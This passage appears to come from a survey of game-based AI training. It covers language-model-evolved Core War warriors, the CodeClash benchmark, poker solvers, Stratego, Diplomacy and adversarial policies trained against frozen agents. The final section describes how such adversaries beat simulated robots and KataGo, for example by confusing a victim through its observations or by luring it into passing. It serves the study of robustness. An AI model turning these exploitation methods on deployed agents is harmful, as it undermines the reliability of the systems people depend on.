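Researchers evolved warriors long before language models could write them. The usual method was genetic programming, which changes programs at random, tests them in battle and keeps the best. One such system, by Corno and colleagues, produced some of the leading warriors for "nano" Core War, a version with a very small memory. According to Kumar and colleagues, most of these methods did not scale to the full-sized game. Random changes usually break a Redcode program, and longer programs can break in more ways.

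Related experiments in artificial life dropped the contest and let programs copy themselves. In Tierra (1991), self-replicating programs in a shared memory competed for processor time, and parasites appeared among them. Its successor Avida gave each program a private part of the memory.

### Digital Red Queen

Kumar and colleagues replaced random mutation with a language model in Digital Red Queen (DRQ), which they published in January 2026. The name refers to the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

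DRQ starts with one warrior, $w_0$. In the first round, it evolves a warrior $w_1$ to beat $w_0$, in the next round a warrior $w_2$ to beat both, and so on. In round $t$, it searches for the warrior $w$ that achieves

$$\max_w \; \mathbb{E}[F_t(w)],$$

where $F_t(w)$ is the fitness of $w$ in a battle with all the earlier warriors, and the expectation is over random starting positions. The winner of this search becomes $w_t$. Earlier warriors never change. Unlike PSRO, DRQ doesn't calculate a mixture of opponents, but simply puts the new warrior in the core with all its predecessors at once.

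The fitness formula divides a fixed reward among the survivors. In a battle of $N$ warriors that lasts $\mathcal{T}$ steps, warrior $i$ receives

$$\text{Fitness}(w_i) = \sum_{\tau=1}^{\mathcal{T}} \frac{N}{\mathcal{T}} \cdot \frac{A^i_\tau}{\sum_j A^j_\tau},$$

where $A^i_\tau$ is 1 if warrior $i$ is still running at step $\tau$ and 0 if it isn't. If two warriors both survive to the end, each scores 1. If one of them kills the other a quarter of the way through, it scores 1.75 and the loser 0.25. The formula therefore rewards a warrior both for surviving and for killing its opponents early.

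With more than two warriors, a program can also gain from fights between the others. If two of four warriors destroy each other halfway through, each of the remaining two scores 1.5 instead of 1 just by surviving. A high score in a late round of DRQ therefore doesn't prove that the new warrior would beat each predecessor in a duel.

### Searching for a warrior with MAP-Elites

Within each round, DRQ uses an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which keeps a varied collection of programs instead of only the best one. It sorts warriors into a grid according to how many processes they start and how many memory cells they use. Each square of the grid holds the best warrior found so far with that kind of behaviour. The search then repeats four steps:

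1. Pick a warrior from the grid at random.
2. Ask a language model to modify it.
3. Run the new version in battle, and record its fitness and behaviour.
4. Put it in the square that matches its behaviour, if that square is empty or holds a weaker warrior.

Keeping different kinds of programs helps because a promising idea may perform badly at first. For example, a program that copies itself but never attacks might lose to every good bomber. An algorithm that kept only the best program would discard it. MAP-Elites compares it only with programs that behave similarly, so it can survive until a later change adds an attack. When Kumar and colleagues put all programs in a single square, the search did significantly worse, especially in later rounds.

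The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, receives a short Redcode manual and the existing program, with an instruction to change the program in ways that might improve it. It doesn't receive the program's battle results. Its main contribution is to propose changes that are more likely to work than random ones, and the battle results determine which changes are kept. Larger models didn't significantly improve the results in preliminary tests, which suggests that the search relied little on the model's strategic ability.

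### Specialists and generalists

As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues ran only the first round of DRQ against each of 294 warriors written by people. Each search tried 1,000 modifications. They compared the results with programs that the language model wrote without any evolution:

| Programs tested | Share of the 294 human warriors |
| --- | --- |
| One program without evolution | 1.7% beaten, on average |
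| Eight programs without evolution, together | 22.1% beaten |
| All the evolved specialists, together | 89.1% beaten; 96.3% beaten or tied |
| One evolved specialist | 27.9% beaten or tied, on average |

The 89.1% result shows that most of the human warriors are easy to exploit, since a fairly short search with a small language model found a specialist program that beat each of them. The 27.9% result shows that most of these specialists are not good players. To benefit from the whole set, someone would have to know the opponent in advance and choose the right program.

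Kumar and colleagues then ran DRQ for many rounds from 96 different starting warriors. They measured each champion's "generality", the share of 317 human-written warriors that it beat or tied in one-on-one battles. Average generality rose over the rounds, even though DRQ did not use this set to choose the champions. One evolved warrior, which they chose as an example of strong performance, beat 80.1% of the human-written warriors and tied another 4.4%.

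This is evidence that training against a succession of adapted opponents can help against opponents from outside training. But generality measures performance only within Core War, since all 317 opponents are Redcode programs and the rules are the same as in training. Because ties count, a warrior that was very hard to kill could also score high without winning often.

Warriors became more general whether each new one faced only the previous champion or a longer history of champions. Training against only the latest version can cycle through the same strategies, but even in the runs with the shortest history, the search began each round with all the earlier champions in its collection. It could therefore reuse old strategies that were no longer among the opponents.

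Kumar and colleagues found that lengthening the history from one champion to ten reduced the number of three-champion cycles by 77%.

They did not test how exploitable the final champions were. A simple test, based on the first experiment, would be to run a new single-round search against each champion and count how often it finds a winning program. Most human warriors failed that test. A champion that passed it would be hard to exploit, at least for this kind of search, whereas a high generality score shows only that the human warriors in the test set usually failed to beat it.

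### Weak convergence

Kumar and colleagues also found that warriors from separate runs came to behave more alike over the rounds, although their source code remained as varied as before. They measured a warrior's behaviour by its scores against each of the 317 human-written programs. They compared this result to convergent evolution, such as mammals and insects evolving eyes independently.

The effect is weak. It appears only in statistics over many runs, and the fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Part of the effect may also come from the measure, because two warriors that beat nearly all the human programs will have similar lists of scores even if they win in different ways.

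The warriors within each run also changed more slowly over time, which is less surprising. The second champion doubles the number of opponents the next warrior faces, but the tenth adds only one to a group of nine or more, so later searches have nearly the same objective as the ones before them.

Warriors that started many processes generally did best, as one would expect in a game where a warrior loses only when all its processes have died. Among warriors that started few processes, those that spread over more of the memory did better.

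### Language models that write warriors against each other

In DRQ, a language model suggests changes and an algorithm selects which to keep. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) leaves both jobs to the model. In this benchmark, models compete in six programming games, including Core War.

A tournament has 15 rounds. In each round, both models first edit their own code, using up to 30 responses with one terminal command each. The two programs then play many games, typically 1,000, and the program that wins more games wins the round. Both models receive the logs before the next round. Their only other information from earlier rounds is what they have written into their own files, and they normally can't see the opponent's code.

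Yang and colleagues tested eight models, all from 2025, and ran ten tournaments for each pair of models in each game. They then calculated Elo ratings, on a scale where 1200 is average:

| Model | Core War | All six games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1641 | 1389 |
| o3 | 1348 | 1343 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1339 | 1223 |
| GPT-5 | 1199 | 1360 |
| Grok Code Fast | 1170 | 1004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1043 | 1125 |
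| Qwen3 Coder | 929 | 952 |
| GPT-5 mini | 926 | 1200 |

The rating gap between the top two models in Core War implies that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would win about 84% of its tournaments against o3. The Core War ratings are uncertain by roughly 45 to 75 points, so some models with similar ratings may be equally good, but larger differences between the two columns are probably real. GPT-5 was close to the top overall but only average at Core War, so skill at writing competitive programs for one game doesn't reliably predict skill at another.

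Yang and colleagues also ran 20 Core War tournaments in which six models competed at once. The ranking was similar to that in two-player tournaments, but the winner changed from one round to the next 48% of the time, compared with 18% with two players. This is likely because a warrior's survival among six depends partly on which of the others destroy each other first.

### Can models beat human experts?

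*CodeClash* states in its abstract that top models lose every round against expert human programmers. This claim is based on one model and one opponent, and the game was not Core War but RobotRumble, in which programs control teams of robots on a grid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost all 150 rounds against one of the best human-written programs available, without winning any of the 37,500 games in those rounds.

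For Core War, Yang and colleagues collected 264 human-written warriors and ranked them by having every pair fight 4,000 battles. A model starts at the bottom of this ladder with a copy of the weakest program and tries to beat the opponents in order. It plays seven rounds against each one and can edit its code before every round. To advance, it has to win the last round and a minimum number of rounds overall. (The paper describes the requirement as stricter than a majority, but its formula gives three wins in seven.) The attempt ends when the model fails to advance, and the model's score is the rank of the last human-written program it beat.

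On a ranking that runs from weakest to strongest, GPT-5 mini reached 260 of 264 in its best attempt. With a different set of editing tools, it reached 262. Two other models in the same comparison reached 205 and 233. Even in RobotRumble, one model reached rank 57 of 58. The abstract's claim is therefore misleading as a general statement about models and human experts.

However, the ladder favors the models. Each human program stays the same while the model edits its own, reads the results and tries again, and the published score is the best of several attempts. The model can also beat all 260 programs one after another without writing a single warrior that could beat them all. In the DRQ experiments, specialists could together beat or tie nearly all the human warriors, although each one alone could beat or tie little more than a quarter of them.

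This may also help explain why GPT-5 mini did so well on the ladder despite having the lowest Core War rating of the eight models. On the ladder, it only had to find a weakness in an opponent that never changed, whereas its tournament opponents were also revising their programs.

### Adapting after a loss

Across all six games, models that lost a round rarely came back stronger, even though they could study the logs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall, but less than a third of those that followed a loss. For o3, the figures were 65% and 26%. After five losses in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won the next round less than 15% of the time, and every other model less than 10%. Yang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to reconsider a strategy that isn't working.

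Part of this drop would occur even if the models adapted well, because losses mostly come against strong opponents. Suppose a model always beats half of its opponents and wins 40% of its rounds against the other half. It wins 70% of rounds overall but only 40% of the rounds that follow a loss, because all its losses come against the stronger half. Separating the effect of poor adaptation from that of opponent strength requires comparing rounds against the same opponent.

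Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether each change to the code had any basis in the logs or in tests. Every model except the two Claude models made changes without such a basis in more than 65% of rounds. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in a majority of rounds (56%), while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about a fifth. On a sample of 100 cases, GPT-5's judgments agreed with the majority of three human judges 88% to 94% of the time, depending on the question.

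These figures also combine all six games, and Core War gives a model less information than most of them. Its logs typically record who won and how long a battle lasted, but not which instruction killed a process. A model can run its own battles in the simulator, but by default it has no copy of the opponent's program to test against. DRQ tested every candidate against the actual opponent, which makes finding a weakness much easier.

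Yang and colleagues also tested what happens when models can read the opponent's code from the previous round. Three models took part:

| Model | Rounds in which it opened the opponent's code | Rounds won | Change from normal rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 points |

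The model that looked at the code least gained the most, so reading the code does not seem to explain the gains. It is also unclear whether these results apply to Core War. The main text of the paper says that the game was Core War, but the appendix says that it was Halite, a game about capturing territory. Halite seems more likely, because GPT-5 was already the best of the three models without access to any code. This matches the Halite ratings, whereas in Core War GPT-5 is more than 400 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5.

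Current models may adapt much better than the ones in *CodeClash*. In StarCraft II, programs written by the newest coding agents did far better than programs written by slightly older agents, and the *CodeClash* models are older than both.

### What Core War lacks

Core War has little hidden information. The warriors start without each other's position, but they can read any cell, and reading only takes time. A warrior can set decoys for a scanner, but it has no private information to conceal or reveal, so the game offers little practice in judging what information an opponent has.

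Redcode is also a toy language that nobody uses outside the game. Kumar and colleagues describe Core War as rich enough to run any computation, but they limited their warriors to 100 instructions, and very few computations of practical interest would fit in a program that short. A trick that works in Redcode, such as bombing every fifth cell, has no direct use against ordinary software, because the operating system normally stops one program from writing to another's memory.

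The experiments so far also produce little that could transfer to other tasks. DRQ improves the warriors but doesn't train the language model that edits them, and *CodeClash* evaluates its models without training them. *CodeClash* suggests using its tournaments for training, which would let researchers test whether a model that has practised on Core War becomes harder to exploit at other tasks.

Small changes can also change the result of a battle. Moving one of two Dwarfs by a single cell can turn a certain draw into a loss. Researchers deal with this by averaging over many starting positions, but changes to a warrior's code can have equally abrupt effects. Kumar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict a warrior's generality from its source code, and it explained only 46% of the variation. This makes it hard to tell from a warrior's code why it wins, or whether the same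 idea would still work after a slight change.

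## Poker, Diplomacy and Stratego, and how the games compare

Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in the smaller forms of poker, but not in StarCraft II, so they can use poker to check how well match results reflect an agent's worst-case performance. Poker also shows how adding players affects the equilibrium guarantee, and what an agent risks by trying to exploit a weak opponent.

### Solving a two-player poker game

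Heads-up limit hold'em is two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes and a cap on the number of raises. In 2015, a group at the University of Alberta announced that it had essentially solved the game. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) give an extended account in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*.

Their method is a version of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a form of self-play. At every decision point, the program keeps a running total of how much better or worse each action would have done than the current policy. It then picks among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. For example, if the totals are 30 for raising, 10 for calling and −20 for folding, it raises 75% of the time and calls 25%. The Alberta group's version, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero, so the program can start folding again as soon as folding would do better than the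 current policy, without making up the 20 first.

The computation took 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand) per hand. With a big blind of $100, a perfect opponent would win about ten cents a hand.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because luck would hide such a small edge. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. Even if she played perfectly, she would have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind Cepheus.

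Bowling and colleagues also matched Cepheus against older programs whose exploitability they knew. All figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Program | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37.1 | 9.2 |

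The 2009 program did slightly better against Cepheus than the 2008 one but was far more exploitable in the worst case. CFR-BR lost about as much to Cepheus as Hyperborean 2011 did, although CFR-BR was only about a third as exploitable. As in the earlier Leduc experiment, results against near-equilibrium play were a poor measure of the worst case.

### No-limit hold'em and Libratus

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to everything they have, and the game is too large to calculate exactly a program's exploitability, or how much it loses to its worst-case opponent. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) introduced a fast way to approximate exploitability and found that the programs that placed second and third in that year's computer poker competition were more exploitable than a player who folds every hand, who loses at most 0.75 big blinds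 a hand on average. Programs that treated similar hands as identical to save memory lost more than 3 big blinds a hand to their worst-case opponent.

In January 2017, a month after that paper, a program called Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus works out a coarse strategy for the whole game in advance, then a finer one during play for the situation it has reached.

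Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands. According to Communications of the ACM, the professionals' basic plan was to find weaknesses in its strategy, but algorithms running in the background repaired them as the match went on. The result shows that four experts couldn't find weaknesses faster than Libratus repaired them, but not how a fixed copy would have done against an opponent with unlimited time to study it.

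### Why the guarantee fails with more than two players

If one player departs from an equilibrium while everyone else keeps to it, by definition she gains nothing. In a two-player zero-sum game, her opponent therefore loses nothing. With three players, her change may leave her own result the same but move money from one opponent to the other, so keeping to an equilibrium policy does not protect a player from such losses.

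Players who work out their equilibria separately may also clash, much as Hanabi partners with different conventions do. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. On a clock face, three players are in equilibrium at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, but also at 1, 5 and 9 or at 2, 6 and 10. If each player follows a different one of these equilibria, they might end up at 12, 5 and 10, with two of them only two hours apart instead of four.

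MacQueen and Wright recover part of the guarantee for games that nearly break up into separate two-player contests. In such a game, a player's result is close to the sum of what she wins or loses against each opponent individually. Let $\delta$ be the largest error from treating the game this way, and $\gamma$ the most any player could gain by changing her policy in one of the two-player contests. In a game with $n$ players, a policy learned through suitable self-play then does worse against new opponents than it did in training by at most

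$$(n-1)\gamma + 2\delta.$$

In the earlier game of two attackers and a defender, the split is exact, so $\delta = 0$, but an attacker could gain β in her contest with the relaxed defender. The bound is 2β, which is exactly what the defender loses if both attack her. The result is useful only when both δ and the possible gain are small.

For a three-player version of Leduc poker, MacQueen and Wright found averages of 0.009 for $\delta$ and 0.004 for $\gamma$, which gives a bound of about 0.026 on losses. On average, the bounds were 2.5 times as large as the actual losses. But these figures only cover opponents that learned through separate runs of the same algorithm, not opponents trained to win against a particular policy. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that multiplayer hold'em is similar because good players stick to a part of the game that nearly splits into games between pairs of players,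 but the full game is too large to check.

### Pluribus

In 2019, Brown and Sandholm introduced Pluribus, which plays six-player no-limit hold'em. They aimed to beat strong humans consistently rather than to find an equilibrium, which would guarantee little with six players.

Pluribus first learned a coarse strategy for the whole game through self-play with a form of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). This training took eight days on one 64-core server, and Brown and Sandholm estimate its cost at about $144. During play, Pluribus searches a few steps ahead for a better strategy.

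In games with hidden information, a program that searches against a fixed model of its opponent can settle on a plan that is easy to exploit. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program chooses first, in secret, and assumes that its opponent will play each move a third of the time. Every choice then looks equally good, so the program may always play rock, and an opponent who notices will switch to paper. Pluribus avoids this by letting each player in its search choose among four ways to continue the hand beyond the point where the search stops: Pluribus's original strategy, or versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. An unbalanced plan then scores badly because opponents can choose a continuation that exploits it. Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets don't reveal which one it has.

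In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, drawn from a pool of 13. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In another test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. These results are fairly good evidence that Pluribus beats professionals, though the size of its advantage is uncertain.

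Pluribus never adapted to its opponents. Each player kept a fixed alias, so the professionals could track each player's habits, but they had only 12 days to do so. Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat the StarCraft II and Dota 2 programs with experience, and suggest that this was because the training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium. The same could happen to Pluribus, since CFR does not guarantee an equilibrium with six players.

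### Playing safe or exploiting a weak opponent

The choice between safe and exploitative play can be shown with a single bet. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips. Mia has an unbeatable hand half of the time and a worthless one otherwise. Leo has a middling hand that beats only the worthless one. Mia may bet 100 chips, and Leo may then call or fold. If she doesn't bet, they compare hands. Mia always bets her strong hands, so what matters is how often she bluffs and how often Leo calls. The table gives Leo's average winnings in chips:

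| Leo's response to a bet | Mia never bluffs | Mia bluffs with half of her weak hands | Mia always bluffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls half of the time | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Always folds | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Always calls | 0 | 25 | 50 |

Leo's equilibrium policy is to call half of the time, which earns him 25 whatever Mia does. If he notices that she never bluffs, he can double his winnings by folding to every bet. But if Mia then starts bluffing with all her weak hands, he wins nothing. She may even have avoided bluffing in small pots so that he would fold in a large one.

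Brown and Sandholm describe the usual compromise as starting with the equilibrium and gradually moving towards exploiting the opponent's weaknesses as they appear. Except in certain restricted ways, this leaves the agent open to counter-exploitation, because the opponent can change strategy at any time. Learning an opponent's habits also takes many hands, and Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that existing methods needed too many to compete with humans outside small games.

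As in rock-paper-scissors, a match against an equilibrium opponent would not reveal the danger, because all three of Leo's policies earn 25 in the middle column.

### Two systems that learn to exploit

Two programs from 2026 use transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to adapt to an opponent during a match. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) extends AlphaHoldem, an earlier poker program that treats each hand independently, by adding a record of all completed hands against the current opponent. One part of the network summarizes each past hand, and another combines the summaries into a model of the opponent.

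The program trains against three groups: strong past versions of itself, a wider range of past versions with various flaws, and hand-written weak players. The weak players include a "maniac" that nearly always raises and a "calling station" that never does. To measure what the history contributes, Murgoci and colleagues tested the same trained agent with and without it. The table shows winnings in big blinds per hand:

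| Game and opponents | With past hands | Without past hands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leduc, weak players from training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc, held-out weak players | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn, weak players from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn, held-out weak players | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The results for held-out players suggest that AlphaExploitem recognizes general styles, not just the players it trained with. However, the held-out players are hand-written variations on similar styles, and almost none change during a match. In the safety test, AlphaExploitem nearly broke even against an equilibrium policy, but as the betting example shows, this is weak evidence that it would be hard to exploit.

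Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, control the trade-off more directly. Their program first plays an equilibrium policy for Leduc poker while learning to predict its opponent's actions. It then learns to exploit the opponents. A weight $\lambda$ determines how strongly training pulls it back towards equilibrium, depending on the opponent's exploitability $\varepsilon$ in big blinds per hand:

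$$\lambda(\varepsilon) = 0.35 \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{0.40}\right).$$

StratFormer trains only to find the best response when its opponent has an exploitability of 0.40 or more. At an exploitability of 0.20, the weight on equilibrium play is 0.175.

In tests against 12 held-out opponents, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium policy did on the same deals. It gained 0.821 against one opponent, an extreme maniac, which accounted for nearly two thirds of the total gain. Without that opponent, the average is 0.041. Against a player who called somewhat too often, it did 0.171 worse than the equilibrium policy, apparently because it kept bluffing someone who rarely folded. Against equilibrium play, it did 0.050 worse.

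Caen and colleagues do not report StratFormer's exploitability. Calculating it exactly would be harder than for an ordinary Leduc policy, because StratFormer's play depends on up to about 375 previous hands, which an opponent could use to mislead it. Researchers could still estimate it by training an exploiter that plays whole matches. This would be the most informative next experiment for both systems.

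### Language models at the poker table

General-purpose language models have improved quickly at poker but were still well behind specialized programs in early 2026. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at two-player no-limit hold'em, without special preparation. All played far worse than the company's own program, GTO Wizard AI, which approximates equilibrium play.

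*PokerSkill* (2026) claims in its subtitle that language models can play expert-level poker "without training or solvers". Such claims are expensive to test. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting cost about $0.30 a hand, so the minimum of 5,000 hands cost about $1,500. That many hands were enough only because a statistical method removed much of the luck from the results. GTO Wizard AI was the only opponent, partly because, by the paper's estimate, others would have required about 30 times as many hands.

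A good score against GTO Wizard AI would not show how much a model could win from weak players. *PokerBench* (2025) trains and tests models on near-equilibrium decisions. It notes that when a model has only partly learned equilibrium play, the relationship between how well it limits losses to an equilibrium player and how well it beats a weak one can be complex.

### Stratego

In Stratego, two players each arrange 40 pieces in secret and try to capture the other's flag. A piece captures pieces of lower rank, but players learn an enemy piece's rank only when it meets one of theirs. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* puts the number of possible game states at $10^{535}$, compared with $10^{164}$ for Texas hold'em. Popular Science's *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* gives an average game length of more than 380 moves.

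Pluribus can consider every hand it might be holding because a player can have only 1,326 combinations of two cards. A Stratego player has roughly $10^{33}$ possible starting arrangements, far too many to go through, so DeepMind's DeepNash did not use search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how DeepNash learned an approximate equilibrium through self-play alone. To prevent cycling, its training method penalizes departures from a reference policy until play converges, then makes the resulting policy the new reference and repeats the process.

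DeepNash won 97% of its games against other programs and 42 of 50 against people online, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game changer*. That put it in the top three on the Stratego platform Gravon.

A newer program, Ataraxos, plays much better and reintroduces search. *Superhuman AI for Stratego* (2025) calls its play "vastly superhuman" and puts the cost at a few thousand dollars. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that Ataraxos won a long match against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and the match was long partly to give him time to find a weakness. The match was a better test of robustness than anonymous ladder games, but a weaker one than a trained exploiter would provide.

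### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets in Europe before the First World War. A unit that attacks another normally fails because the two are equally strong, but it succeeds if a second unit supports it, so players need allies. They negotiate in private and then reveal their orders simultaneously, so a neighbour who promised support may attack instead. Players keep their promises only because breaking them could lose them future cooperation.

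Self-play can produce agents that do badly with people even in Diplomacy without negotiation. MacQueen and Wright cite DORA, a program for this version of the game, which did well against copies of itself but poorly against human-like agents. Some of DORA's creators later used human play to guide training, much as DeepMind had done with AlphaStar.

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, plays the full game of Diplomacy and negotiates in English. A language model writes its messages, while a planning component predicts the other players' moves and chooses Cicero's. Success at the full game requires persuasion, planning and a sense of whom to trust, so a win alone doesn't show which of these an agent is good at. Social-deduction games such as Werewolf, in which a hidden minority lie about their role and the other players try to identify them, focus more narrowly on detecting lies.

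### Choosing a game

The table compares the seven games in the forms that researchers mostly use:

| Game | Interests | Hidden information | Players | Can researchers compute exploitability? | Cost of a game | Can an opponent alter the agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarCraft II | Opposed | Much, but players can scout | 2 | No, only estimate it | High: about ten minutes of play and thousands of actions | No |
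| Hanabi | Shared | Each player's own cards | 2–5 | Not applicable; cross-play instead | Very low | No |
| Core War | Opposed | Little | 2 or more | No, but a search can find winning programs | Low | Yes, its running code |
| Go | Opposed | None | 2 | No, only estimate it | Moderate: a network evaluates many positions per move | No |
| Poker | Opposed | Private cards | 2–6 | Exactly in small two-player forms; estimates in no-limit | Low for specialized programs; up to $0.30 a hand for language models | No |
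| Diplomacy | Mixed | Private talks and simultaneous orders | 7 | No; the two-player guarantee doesn't apply | High, especially with negotiation | No, but it can mislead the agent |
| Stratego | Opposed | Ranks of up to 40 enemy pieces | 2 | No, only estimate it | Moderate: hundreds of moves | No |

Small poker games are best for testing whether a new training method lowers exploitability, because researchers can compute exploitability exactly. Stratego can then test whether the method still works with far more hidden information, though researchers can only estimate the result. StarCraft II is suited to testing whether a league can cover a huge range of strategies, but few groups can afford to repeat the experiment.

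Go has no hidden information, so an agent that loses to a strange strategy has misjudged a position it could see in full. Such errors are easier to study than bad guesses about an opponent's cards. Core War is the only one of the seven games in which an opponent can rewrite the agent while it runs. Hanabi tests whether agents can work with unfamiliar partners who share their goal, and Diplomacy tests whether they can decide whom to trust when the players' goals only partly overlap.

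## Opponents trained to beat one agent

The third premise in the case for training on games is that agents trained against learning opponents become hard to exploit. Researchers can test this directly by freezing a finished agent, the victim, and training an adversarial policy against it. If the premise held, these attacks would fail or need about as much computing power as training an equally strong player from scratch. Researchers have tried them on simulated robots, Go programs and fighting-game agents, and most have succeeded. In Go, where the computing power required is best known, a successful attack often took less than 15% of what was used to train the victim.

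The attacker can only make legal moves, so it can't tamper with the victim's inputs directly, and it can't read the victim's weights (the numbers that training sets inside the network). But it can play against the victim any number of times, and the victim is frozen, meaning that it doesn't learn from these games. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) defends giving the attacker this advantage on the grounds that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce new faults.

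### Simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries to beat the simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker and reach a finish line. A normal blocker stops the runner 47% of the time, while the adversary stops it 86% of the time. The adversary drops to the ground and stays there in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched.

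The victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps against older versions of their opponents. The adversaries trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

To find out why this worked, the researchers hid the adversary from the victim. They replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed, typical value and left everything else unchanged:

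| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Adversary wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see its opponent | 78% | About 1% |

The runner does worse when it can't see a normal blocker but becomes almost unbeatable when it can't see the adversary, so the adversary must have been winning through what the runner observed and not by getting in its way. Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the result, because opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time in this game.

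The attack was less reliable elsewhere. In sumo wrestling, a player who falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the adversary did worse than normal opponents. It also did much worse when the wrestlers were four-legged "ants". Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what the victim observes. A humanoid's joint positions take 24 numbers to describe, compared with 15 for an ant's. But the bodies also differ in other ways, and a four-legged robot is probably harder to topple.

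Even an agent irrelevant to a victim's task can mislead the victim. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found this in simple settings where the victim should have learned to ignore the other agent's position. The same adversaries also worsened the performance of victim robots they hadn't trained against. The effect disappeared with one form of training, perhaps because the victim had by then encountered most of the possible observations. According to the paper, such broad coverage is unlikely to be feasible in more complex settings.

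Training the victim further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%. However, a runner that trained only against the adversary forgot how to play against a normal blocker, and one that trained against both lost to the normal blocker almost ten percentage points more often than before. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners, and the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. They had to win by lying down where the runner would trip over them, because the retrained runners could no longer be confused from a distance.

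*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends such attacks to settings with more than two parties. It reports that CAMP, a defence against attackers who manipulate the environment, had no effect on these attacks.

These robots were well below human level, so their weaknesses could simply have been due to poor play. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human, so testing them was a way to check this.

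### KataGo and the first attack on it

Go players compete for territory, and they can capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo, a free program first published in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when the attacks began. Its neural network, trained by self-play, suggests moves for each position and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses these outputs to search through ways the game might continue. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. Without search, KataGo follows its network's suggestions, and the 2022 version played about as well as a top-100 European player this way. With 4,096 visits, it was much stronger than the best humans.

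In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked this version with a method they call victim-play. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When it searches ahead, it predicts KataGo's replies with KataGo's network, rather than with its own as in ordinary self-play. This requires slightly more access than in the robot experiments, because the attacker must be able to run the victim's network on any position, but anyone who downloads KataGo can do this.

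The adversary starts with random weights and would lose every game against a full-strength KataGo, so it first trains against an early, weak version. Whenever it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version, and eventually to the latest version with more and more visits (search steps per move).

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. It lured KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go, then passed as well. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues easily removed this weakness by stopping KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

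### The cyclic attack

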